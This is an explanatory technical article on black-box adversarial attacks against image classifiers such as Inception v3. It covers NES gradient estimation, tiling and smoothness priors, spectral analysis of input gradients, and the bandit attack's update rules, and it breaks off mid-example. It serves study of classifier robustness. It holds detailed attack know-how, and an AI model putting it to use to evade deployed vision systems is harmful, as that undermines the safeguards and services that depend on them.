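# Spatial smoothness and tiling priors in black-box attacks on image classifiers

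## What does an attacker who sees only scores have to estimate?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image slightly, so that the classifier assigns the wrong label while a person still recognises the picture. Early attacks on neural networks used the model's weights and the derivatives computed from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits images and uses only the model's outputs to work out which change to make. Each submitted image is a query, and the main difficulty is the number of queries needed. Between 2018 and 2020 researchers greatly reduced that number by assuming that neighbouring pixels should change together, in tiles, blocks, squares or stripes. This is an assumption about the classifier's input gradient, which an outsider can measure only with a large number of queries.

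### Classifiers, budgets and access

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score per class. Many of the experiments use Inception v3, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its input is a 299 × 299 pixel image with three colour channels, or 268,203 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A final softmax function usually turns the raw scores (logits) into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

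*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, x̂ is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different top class, all its values lie between 0 and 1, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

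Attacks usually measure the distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε = 0.05 lets every value move by up to 5% of its range, about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow an ℓ2 length of 5 on ImageNet, which changes each input value of Inception v3 by just under 0.01 if the attacker spreads it evenly. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of about 26. The ℓ∞ budget applies to each value separately, and attackers usually push nearly all of them to the limit. Under ℓ2, a larger change to one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others.

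NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates score-based attacks, in which the attacker obtains confidence scores or logits, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker obtains only the final label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 under three kinds of access. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. At the price they quote for one commercial image service, $2.40 per thousand queries, a million queries would cost $2,400.

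Attacks normally run under a query limit, most often 10,000 per image. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack as successful if it finds an image within the perturbation budget whose margin is below zero before the queries run out. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack fails.

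### What the gradient is for

Let L(x) be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. The input gradient g lists how fast L changes as each of the input values changes. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d,

where d is the number of inputs. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals +ε or −ε, with the same sign as gᵢ. Only the signs of the gradient matter there. Under an ℓ2 budget the best perturbation points along g itself. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step for the ℓ∞ case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever it strays out.

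An attacker who knows the weights gets g from one backward pass through the network. An attacker who sees only scores can compute L at any chosen point, and nothing else, so g has to come from differences between values of L. For a direction v and a small step size h, the finite difference

(L(x + hv) − L(x)) / h

approximates the inner product of g with v, which is the slope of the loss along v. A smaller h makes the approximation more accurate but leaves the difference more exposed to rounding and noise. If v changes a single input value, the result is one entry of the gradient. Repeating this for every input of Inception v3 takes 268,203 queries plus one for the starting point, 268,204 in all, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, point out. That buys a single gradient, for a single step, at nearly 27 times the usual limit for the whole attack. ZOO, a 2017 attack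 that introduced the method for neural networks, uses a symmetric difference with a query on each side of x, which Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, put at two queries per input value before the attack's various economies.

### Random directions

The cheaper route is to change all the inputs at once, in random directions. The estimator that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues took from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of derivative-free optimisation methods, works as follows. Draw n vectors u₁, …, uₙ whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. For each, query the classifier at x + σu and at x − σu, with σ a small constant. Weight each direction by the difference between the two results and take the average:

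ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here F is the score or loss under attack. A direction along which F rises steeply gets a large positive weight in the sum, and one along which F falls gets a negative weight. Averaged over many draws, the result points along the gradient, because the random components of the directions cancel and the components along the gradient do not. The attack then uses the estimate ĝ in PGD as if it were the true gradient. In the 2018 experiments, it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks.

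NES is still used. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe a one-sided version of the estimator as widely used, and *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes NES among the six score-based attacks that it adapts. Javeri and colleagues also discuss the other common approach, random search, which tries a random change and keeps it only if the loss moves in the right direction. Random search does not explicitly estimate the gradient g, but for small changes the improvement has the same sign as the inner product between the change and g, so both kinds of attack depend on finding directions that align with the gradient.

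### Why NES is hard to beat without further knowledge

Each finite difference gives one linear equation about g. Put k queried directions into the rows of a matrix A and the k measured slopes into a vector y, and everything the attacker has learned is A g = y. With a hundred equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest of them,

ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ y,

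whereas NES, up to a constant factor, computes Aᵀy. The two differ only through AAᵀ, the table of inner products among the queried directions. Random directions in a space of very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so this table is close to the identity matrix. For 100 directions in 268,203 dimensions, standard results on random matrices put its eigenvalues within about 4% of 1.

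Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that, for k queries in d dimensions, the gap between the two estimators' inner products with g is, with high probability, at most of order √(k/d) times a logarithmic factor, in units of the gradient's squared length. The constants are loose, so for 100 queries in 300,000 dimensions the bound allows a gap of 5/4, more than the largest possible gap, and for 10 queries it allows 1/2. The theorem therefore establishes that the two estimators nearly coincide when queries are few relative to the dimension, but for the query counts and dimensions in real attacks, the better evidence is that the directions are nearly perpendicular.

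The match matters because least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator when the measurement noise is Gaussian. With far fewer queries than dimensions, the minimum-norm solution has the smallest error among estimators that fit the measurements exactly. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives a geometric version. Among all estimates built from the measured slopes, the one best aligned with g is the projection of g onto the space that the queried directions span, which is exactly what minimum-norm least squares returns. These results assume that g could be any vector, so they don't cover an attacker with a prior, meaning an assumption about the gradient made before any query.

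### How good the estimate is

The natural measure of an estimate's quality is its cosine similarity with g, which is 1 when the two have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If g is scaled to length 1, the squares of its components along any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the directions are random, each square averages 1/d by symmetry. After q queries, one per direction, the projection of g onto the queried directions captures q of these components. The expected squared cosine is therefore q/d, as Cheng and colleagues derive, and the cosine itself is about √(q/d).

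For Inception v3, if each of 100 queries tests one random direction, the estimated gradient has an expected cosine with the true gradient of about √(100 / 268,203) ≈ 0.019, an angle of nearly 89 degrees. The paired form of NES uses two queries per direction, so 100 queries cover only 50 directions and the cosine falls to about 0.014. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 67,000 directions. The same square-root relationship holds when the attacker sees only labels, and the number of dimensions dominates there too. For *QEBA* (2020), a decision-based attack, the expected cosine is c·√(B/m) for B random directions in m dimensions, where c is between about 0.64 and 1.

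*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for convex problems in d dimensions, a method that reads two function values per step needs on the order of d/α² steps to come within α of the best value, while a method given gradients needs on the order of 1/α². No method limited to two values per step can improve on the first rate by more than a logarithmic factor. A network's loss is not convex, so the bound is only a guide for attacks.

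### How good it has to be

NES attacks succeed even when the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is only 0.019. An experiment in *Prior Convictions* helps explain why. Ilyas and colleagues took the true gradient signs for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept a chosen percentage of them, set the rest to +1 or −1 by coin flip, and took a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05. When they kept a random 20% of the signs, the classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images. That figure may include some images the classifier already got wrong, because the sample was of images in general.

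Half of the coin flips come out right, so about 60% of all signs matched in that test and 40% did not. In the linear approximation above, the mismatches cancel most of the gain from the matches, so the step raises the loss by about a fifth as much as a perfect one would. That can be enough, because tiny contributions from 268,203 inputs add up to a large change in the loss.

The experiment does not show that one NES estimate is enough, because the spoiled sign vector still has a cosine of 0.2 with the true one, ten times what a hundred random queries give. By the √(q/d) rule, an estimate with a cosine of 0.2 requires about 10,700 directions, more than the usual query limit for the entire attack. NES attacks instead take many steps based on poor estimates. In the ℓ∞ comparison in *Prior Convictions*, each step used 100 samples and moved every input value by 0.01, a fifth of the allowed perturbation.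 The errors in successive estimates are mostly unrelated and tend to cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up as long as the gradient changes slowly.

### Counting queries

The standard measure of an attack's efficiency is the average number of queries over only the images on which it succeeded. A stronger attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries, so its average goes up.

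Average query counts can mislead when attacks succeed on different images. In *Prior Convictions*, a version of the bandit attack that reuses earlier gradient estimates but does not use tiles averaged 1,781 queries on Inception v3 under the ℓ∞ budget, against 1,735 for NES. However, it failed on 11.6% of images, while NES failed on 22.2%, and on the images that NES broke, it averaged only 1,214 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues met the same problem under the ℓ2 budget when they compared their Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, which tries cosine patterns one at a time. When they recomputed the averages on images that all of their compared attacks had broken, the order of the two attacks reversed.

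| Attack on Inception v3 | Failure rate | Average over own successes | Average over shared images | Average with each failure entered as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (ℓ∞) | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| Bandit attack without tiles (ℓ∞) | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| SimBA-DCT (ℓ2) | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | 3,970 |
| Square Attack (ℓ2) | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | 1,732 |

The last column is calculated from the two columns before the shared-image figures. It follows a convention from the supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which counts every failed image as having used the full query limit. This rewards success, but the result depends on an arbitrary limit. With a limit of 100,000, the gaps would widen without any change in the attacks. Averaging only over shared images avoids this problem but drops the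 hard images, where the better attack often has its advantage. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) therefore reports the average on NES's successes as well as the success rate and the ordinary average and median.

Medians help somewhat, because a few very long attacks barely raise them. The Square Attack had the lower median in the ℓ2 comparison, 385 queries to 564, even when counted over its own successes. An average is nearly meaningless without the failure rate. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, reports the average, the median and the success rate together, and *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, also compares the size of the perturbations.

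### Spatial frequency

If NES is near the best that an attacker can do in ignorance of g, doing much better requires knowing something about g. *Prior Convictions* found that 5,000 ImageNet gradients were not concentrated in a small number of terms when described by pixels, wavelets (small localised waves) or principal components. If they had been, compressive sensing could have recovered them from few measurements. Smoothness, the tendency of neighbouring entries to be alike, is a different sort of structure. It can be measured by spatial frequency or by the tiled cosine, which compares a gradient with its own average over square tiles.

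Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. A slow fade from light to dark has low frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest frequency an image can hold. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of cosine waves of increasing frequency. For a row of four pixels there are four waves:

- constant: (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50)
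- half a cycle: (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65)
- one cycle: (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50)
- one and a half cycles: (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27)

The coefficient of each wave in a pattern is the inner product of the wave and the pattern. The perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1), which is two blocks of two pixels, has coefficients 0, 1.85, 0 and −0.77. Their squares add up to 4, the squared length of the pattern, and the half-cycle wave accounts for 85% of that total. The alternating perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1) has coefficients 0, 0.77, 0 and 1.85, with 85% of the total at the highest frequency. The block pattern is therefore mostly low-frequency, but the sharp edge between the blocks adds some of the fastest wave.

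The DCT writes each colour channel of an image as a weighted sum of waves, each the product of a horizontal wave and a vertical one. Vertical stripes one pixel wide, for example, have a very high frequency from left to right and zero frequency from top to bottom. There are as many waves as pixels, and the transform preserves ℓ2 lengths and angles, so an ℓ2 budget is the same whether a perturbation is described by its pixels or by its wave coefficients. The transform does not preserve ℓ∞ size. On a 299 × 299 channel, a single wave of ℓ2 length 1 has a coefficient of 1 but changes no pixel by more than about 0.007.

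An attacker can also build perturbations only from the lowest fraction r of frequencies along each side, which span the low-frequency subspace. With r = 1/8, this subspace has about 1/64 of the original dimensions, or roughly 4,200 for Inception v3. An estimate from a hundred random directions in it would have a cosine of roughly 0.15 with the part of the gradient inside the subspace and would give no information about the part outside.

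## How smooth are input gradients, and what is the smoothness worth in queries?

Restricting the search to smooth perturbations saves queries only if the gradient is fairly smooth, because the search gives no information about the gradient's non-smooth part. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much of the gradient is preserved when neighbouring pixels must share a value.

### The tiled-cosine experiment

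The tiled cosine, c_k, was computed from the input gradients of 5,000 random ImageNet images. Each colour channel of a gradient was divided into tiles of k × k pixels, and every entry in a tile was replaced with the tile's mean. c_k is the cosine similarity between this blurred gradient and the original.

Suppose a 2 × 2 tile holds the gradient entries 3, 1, 2 and 2. Replacing each entry with their mean, 2, reduces the squared length from 18 to 16, so the cosine between the original and averaged entries is √(16/18) ≈ 0.94. If the entries are 3, −1, 2 and −2, the squared length is still 18, but the mean is only 0.5, so the averaged entries have a squared length of 1 and the cosine falls to 0.24. Averaging keeps only what neighbouring entries have in common. The blurred gradient is the projection of g onto the space of perturbations that are constant on every tile, and c_k² is the share of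 the gradient's squared length that lies in that space.

Ilyas and colleagues plotted the average c_k against tile length, without listing the values, and described the similarity as relatively high even for large tiles. They concluded that an attacker can divide the number of unknowns by k² and still estimate a vector that points in nearly the gradient's direction. Their bandit attack, which builds on this idea, uses 6-pixel tiles. However, the number of queries falls by less than a factor of k², because the blurred gradient is only part of the true one.

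### Converting the cosine into queries

An attacker who queries only along directions that are constant on tiles searches a space of m = d/k² dimensions, where d is the number of input values. The slope of the loss along such a direction depends only on the blurred gradient, because the part that averaging removes sums to zero within every tile. By the argument that gave q/d for pixel search, q perpendicular random directions yield an estimate whose expected squared cosine with the blurred gradient is q/m. The cosine with the true gradient is smaller by the factor c_k:

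- pixel search: √(q/d)
- tile search: c_k · √(q/m) = k · c_k · √(q/d)

For the same number of queries, tiles therefore multiply the cosine by k·c_k. Since the cosine grows with the square root of q, tiles divide the number of queries needed for a given cosine by (k·c_k)². This factor is the share of the gradient's squared length inside the tile space, c_k², divided by the tile space's share of the dimensions, 1/k².

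Tiles break even at c_k = 1/k. A white-noise gradient, whose entries are independent with zero mean and equal variance, has exactly this value. The mean of k² such entries has 1/k² of the variance of a single entry, so c_k² = 1/k².

Restricting the search to a random subspace doesn't help either. As *QEBA* points out, a random subspace holds, on average, a share of the gradient's squared length equal to its share of the dimensions. An attacker who searches only among 7,450 random perpendicular directions needs 36 times fewer queries to estimate the gradient inside that subspace, but the subspace holds only 1/36 of the gradient's squared length. A subspace helps only when it holds more of the gradient than its share of the dimensions.

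For Inception v3, 6-pixel tiles cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,450, or 7,500 if the attack uses a full grid of 50 × 50 tiles per channel. The table gives the result for three illustrative values of c₆.

| Tiled cosine c₆ | Gain in cosine | Query saving | Cosine after 100 queries | Queries for a cosine of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (white noise) | 1 | 1 | 0.019 | 2,680 |
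| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.035 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 0.058 | 300 |

When c₆ is below 1/6, a tile search needs more queries than a pixel search, nearly three times as many at c₆ = 0.1. A tile search also cannot exceed a cosine of c_k, however many queries it uses. A pixel search overtakes it after about c_k²·d queries, which is 24,000 for c₆ = 0.3 and 67,000 for c₆ = 0.5. Both are well above the usual limit of 10,000, so this cap hardly matters in practice.

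*QEBA* proves the same rule for attackers who see only labels. In its measurements, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions of a 224 × 224 image held half of the gradient's length, a cosine of 0.5 between the gradient and its projection. By the rule above, using this subspace doubles the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, so an attacker needs only a quarter of the queries to reach the same cosine. According to the paper, the subspace raises the cosine after 100 queries from about 0.02 to 0.06, a factor of three, but its formula allows at most 0.052 in the subspace.

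### A test of tiles on their own

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives nearly the same expression for score-based attacks. In this analysis, the best-scaled estimate recovers a share c_k²·q/(m + q − 1) of the gradient's squared length. The extra q − 1 appears because independent random directions are not exactly perpendicular. With 50 queries and 7,500 unknowns, it changes the result by less than 1%.

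They also ran RGF (random gradient-free) with and without tiles on 1,000 ImageNet images under an ℓ2 budget. RGF is a close relative of NES that compares each randomly perturbed image with the unperturbed one. The tiled version drew random values on a 50 × 50 × 3 grid and enlarged them to the size of the image. On Inception v3, tiles cut the average from 1,309 queries to 910 and raised the success rate from 97.7% to 99.1%. The average fell from 749 to 372 on VGG-16 and from 673 to 429 on ResNet-50, with success rates above 99% on both networks with and without tiles.

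These savings, between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, are small compared with the figures in the table. This is partly because the squared saving applies when an attacker wants an estimate of a given quality, whereas this attack used 50 queries per step regardless of quality. Each step had a length of 2, and the average untiled attack on Inception v3 took about 26 steps. Because successive estimates are mostly error, the steps are nearly perpendicular and add up to a distance of only about 2 × √26 ≈ 10, well inside the budget of 16.4. If the budget does not limit the attack, the loss rises at each step in proportion to the cosine, and tiles shorten the attack by a factor of k·c_k rather than its square. The ratio of 1,309 to 910 queries would then correspond to a c₆ of about 0.24. This figure is rough because the loss is not really linear and the averages cover only successful attacks.

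Tiles made a larger difference against classifiers that process the image before classifying it. The success rate rose from 41.5% to 70.4% with JPEG compression, from 19.5% to 54.9% with random resizing and padding, and from 50.3% to 83.7% with a denoising network. Compression and denoising both remove fine detail, so they probably remove less of a smooth perturbation.

### Smoothness and low frequency are the same fact

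Averaging over a tile is a filter, and its effect on a wave depends only on the wave's frequency. If f is the frequency in cycles per pixel, averaging k neighbours in a row multiplies the wave's amplitude by

H(f) = sin(πkf) / (k · sin(πf)).

A square tile averages in both directions, so it multiplies a wave with horizontal frequency f₁ and vertical frequency f₂ by H(f₁)·H(f₂). Let S(f₁, f₂) be the gradient's power spectrum, meaning the squared length that the gradient holds at each pair of frequencies. Then

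c_k² = Σ S(f₁, f₂) · H(f₁)² · H(f₂)² / Σ S(f₁, f₂),

where both sums run over all frequencies. The squared tiled cosine is the share of the gradient's power that passes the filter.

The formula comes from averaging the gradient over a k × k window centred on every pixel in turn. The Fourier transform preserves squared length, so the squared length of this running average is the numerator of the formula. A grid of tiles uses the running average at only one position per tile and copies each value k² times. If the gradient is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the running average has the same expected square at every position, so the tiled version has the same expected squared length. Even for a single gradient that is not stationary, the formula gives the average of c_k² over all k² ways of placing the grid, apart from effects at the image border.

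For 6-pixel tiles and waves that vary in only one direction, the filter keeps the following shares of the power:

| Wave repeats every | 48 pixels | 24 pixels | 12 pixels | 6 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power kept | 95% | 82% | 41% | 0% | 6% |

White noise has equal power at all frequencies. H² averages 1/k over all frequencies in each direction, so the formula gives c_k² = 1/k², the break-even value again. A gradient exceeds this value when its power is skewed towards low frequencies. Tiles differ from the low-frequency subspace because the filter fades gradually instead of cutting off sharply, and because the edges of a tiled perturbation contain some high frequencies.

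### Measured spectra

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. The same holds for the DCT and any other transform that preserves lengths and angles. When an attacker adds a small cosine wave to the image, the loss therefore changes at a rate equal to the gradient's coefficient for that wave. The gradient's power spectrum measures the network's first-order sensitivity at each frequency. Only this spatial frequency is relevant to tiles. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) distinguishes it from the frequency along pixel values, which describes how rapidly the output changes as a pixel gets brighter or darker.

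For 1,000 validation images per dataset, Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the gradient over the colour channels, took its Fourier transform, and added up the power in rings of equal width around zero frequency. Standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Inception v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was sensitive to middle and high ones. A tile size tuned on Inception v3 may therefore work less well on other networks.

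A gradient whose spectrum looks broad in these plots is still smooth enough to save queries. The number of coefficients in a ring is proportional to its radius, so white noise would produce a curve that rises towards high frequencies. A flat curve therefore means that the power per coefficient falls as the frequency rises. If the power were equal in every ring up to the highest frequency that a row of pixels can represent, the filter formula would give a c₆ of about 0.40 and a nearly sixfold query saving.

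The plots do not translate exactly into tiled cosines. They omit the zero-frequency component, which tiling preserves, so the gradient looks less smooth than it is. Averaging the colour channels could have the opposite effect if fine detail differs more between channels than coarse structure does.

The training data matter as much as the network. ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, responded most to high frequencies, while those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number images, responded most to low ones. Tiles should therefore save fewer queries on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, moved the response towards low frequencies on all three datasets. Large tiles should therefore be a better prior against such networks, although the networks are harder to fool in other respects.

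Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that perturbations from gradient-based attacks have spectra that closely resemble those of the gradients. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) measures perturbation spectra on 224 × 224 images, sorting the power into six bands that reach up to 112 cycles per image. Six-pixel tiles pass less than about 15% of the power at any frequency in the top two bands, which begin at 28 cycles per image.

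### Where the smoothness comes from

Ilyas and colleagues say gradients are smooth because nearby pixels in images tend to be alike. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Krishnamachari and colleagues support a link with the training data. Networks trained on heavily blurred, pixelated or JPEG-compressed images responded more to low frequencies than a network trained on clean images. Training on images with severe random noise had the same effect, even though noise does not make neighbouring pixels more alike. It does make fine detail a less reliable guide to the label, so the gradient seems to reflect which frequencies are useful for the task as well as which are strong in the images.

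Convolutions are one way the data can influence the gradient. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and the backward pass spreads the gradient at each output over the pixels under the filter, in proportion to the filter's weights. A filter whose weights vary slowly gives neighbouring pixels similar gradients, while a filter that subtracts one pixel from the next gives them opposite gradients. In frequency terms, the backward pass multiplies the spectrum of the backpropagated signal by the spectrum of each filter.

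The filters in turn come from training on images. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) shows that the training gradient of a filter contains the image's spectrum as a factor. Natural images have much more power at low frequencies, so the low-frequency parts of a filter receive much larger updates. In the paper's experiment, dividing by the average image spectrum made training at least ten times faster but did not change the final filters, which weakens this imbalance as an explanation of why trained networks have smooth gradients.

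### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

The operations that networks use to shrink their feature maps leave fine patterns in the gradient. A convolution with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, so the weights applied to a pixel depend on its position in the grid. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every 2 × 2 square and −1 at the fourth.

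Every 2 × 2 tile of this pattern has a mean of 0.5, so averaging keeps a quarter of the squared length. The tiled cosine c₂ is therefore 0.5, the break-even value for 2-pixel tiles. Larger tiles that fit the grid have the same mean, so c₄ and c₈ are also 0.5, and the query savings rise to factors of 4 and 16. A quarter of the pattern's power is at zero frequency, and the rest is at the highest frequencies, which all these tiles remove. Grid patterns can cancel the benefit of small tiles while leaving large ones useful, if there is a smooth component beneath them.

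Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps the largest value in each small window, and in the backward pass only that value's position receives gradient. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the window. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, followed gradients back through the layers of a ResNet-50 and found that high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling operation. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the architecture can produce these patterns without training. The jumps largely depended on the type of pooling, since a version with average-pooling behaved differently.

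Muzellec and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the gradient and checked how well the rest predicted the change in the network's output under small perturbations. The error was very close to that of the full gradient, and well below the error from replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or noise. This held for ResNet50V2, ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and a vision transformer. If it also holds for the larger steps of an attack, the part of the gradient that tiles discard matters less than its share of the squared length suggests, and c_k understates the benefit of a smooth prior. However, their test was designed to study explanations of a network's decisions and did not include an attack.

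### Smooth gradients are not sparse

In a sparse gradient, a few of the d entries account for nearly all the squared length, but the attacker does not know which ones. Compressive sensing can find the s largest entries with roughly s·log(d/s) measurements, far fewer than d when s is small.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for sparsity in pixels, wavelets and principal components by sorting each gradient's components by size and computing how much of the gradient the largest ones held. They found no significant sparsity in any of the three bases, though they note that gradients might be sparse in some other basis.

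This is compatible with the gains from tiles. If the 7,450 tile values hold a quarter of the gradient's squared length (c₆ = 0.5), tiles cut the queries to a ninth, because the attacker knows in advance where that quarter lies and needs only a rough estimate of it. Compressive sensing would need about 27,000 measurements, far more than the usual limit, to locate 7,450 important components at unknown positions, and the other three quarters of the squared length would remain as interference.

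Later optimisation methods nevertheless assume something close to sparsity. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) calls a gradient compressible if its i-th largest entry is at most i^(−1/p) times the gradient's length, for some p between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. The assumption is very strong for images, because even in the weakest case, with p close to 1, it implies that the 100 largest entries hold at least 99% of the squared length. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 test.

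Their evidence is a plot of sorted gradient entries at 100 random points, computed for ImageNet attacks within random 1,000-dimensional subspaces. The entries decay, but so do the entries of a pure noise vector when sorted by size. The plot would have to show that the decay is fast enough and that it persists across all 268,203 inputs.

In *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021) introduced a successor, ZO-BCD, which searches for perturbations in wavelet coordinates. They expected gradients to be even sparser there than in pixels. But Ilyas and colleagues had found no significant sparsity in the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient, which is the same as the gradient in wavelet coordinates when the transform preserves lengths and angles. ZO-BCD still fooled Inception v3 on 96% of images, with an average ℓ2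 distortion of 13.7.

Such results are weak evidence for the assumption because, as the ZORO paper notes, the method's estimate is still likely to point in a useful direction when the gradient is neither sparse nor compressible. ZORO also didn't save queries in its own ImageNet test, where it succeeded on 90% of 100 images while changing under 1% of the pixels. It averaged 59 steps, against 172 for ZO-AdaMM, the most successful of the three methods in the comparison. But ZORO used 50 queries per step and ZO-AdaMM used 10, so ZORO needed about 2,950 queries and ZO-AdaMM about 1,720.

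## How does the bandit attack use a tile prior?

On its own, a tile prior only shrinks the space of directions that the attacker has to search. The attack in *Prior Convictions* combines it with a gradient estimate that is kept from one step to the next and corrected with each new pair of queries. The attack relies on the gradient being similar at neighbouring pixels, which Ilyas and colleagues call the data-dependent prior, and on the gradient changing little when the image changes little, which they call the time-dependent prior.

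The attack is named after bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action in each round, learns only the loss of that action, and updates a running record. In the attack, the action is a guess at the gradient, and the loss is the negative inner product of the guess with the true gradient. The attacker approximates this loss with finite differences.

### One round of the attack

With 6-pixel tiles on Inception v3, the record is a vector v of about 7,500 numbers, one per tile and colour channel, all starting at zero. Let U(v) be the image-sized pattern made by copying each number over its tile. A round then runs as follows:

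1. Draw a random vector u of the same size as v, with independent Gaussian entries scaled so that u has a length of about 1.
2. Form two opposite probes around the current guess, v + δu and v − δu, and enlarge both to the size of the image.
3. Add a small multiple β of each probe to the image, query the classifier, and compute Δ = [L(x + β·U(v + δu)) − L(x + β·U(v − δu))] / (βδ) · u.
4. Update the guess v with Δ.
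5. Move the image a distance h in the direction of U(v), and pull it back inside the budget if necessary.

The published pseudocode takes the image step first, using the previous round's guess. It also has a sign error. Its Δ estimates the gradient of the negative inner product, a loss the attack is meant to minimize, but the update adds Δ to v. The order of the two losses in step 3 corrects this.

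If the loss is nearly linear, the difference in step 3 equals 2βδ times the slope of the loss along U(u). That slope is the sum, over all tiles, of the tile's entry in u times the total of the gradient inside the tile. Δ therefore points along u if the loss rises in that direction and against u if it falls. Over many draws of u, Δ averages to a multiple of the tile totals, so variation of the gradient within a tile has no effect.

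To first order, the current guess v also cancels out of the difference. It matters only through curvature, because the two queries measure the slope at x + β·U(v), slightly ahead in the direction the attack is already moving. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song accordingly compare the time-dependent prior to Nesterov's momentum, an optimisation method that carries part of each step into the next.

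The update in step 4 depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget it is plain addition, v ← v + ηΔ, and the image then moves a fixed length h along U(v). Under an ℓ∞ budget every entry of v has to stay between −1 and 1, and the attack uses the exponentiated-gradient update. It turns each entry into a probability, p = (v + 1)/2, and replaces p with

p·exp(ηΔ) / [p·exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−ηΔ)],

before converting back with v = 2p − 1. Here p acts as a degree of belief that the gradient is positive in that tile. The update adds 2ηΔ to the log-odds of p, which is the same as v ← tanh(artanh(v) + ηΔ). Evidence thus adds up as it does under ℓ2, but the result can't leave the permitted range. The image step uses only the signs of U(v).

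### Two rounds on a 4 × 4 image

Take an image of 4 × 4 pixels with one colour channel and 2 × 2 tiles, so that v has four entries. Suppose the gradient, unknown to the attacker, has these values:

- top left: 3, 1, 2, 2 (total 8)
- top right: −1, 0, 0, −3 (total −4)
- bottom left: 1, −1, 0, 0 (total 0)
- bottom right: 2, 2, 1, 3 (total 8)

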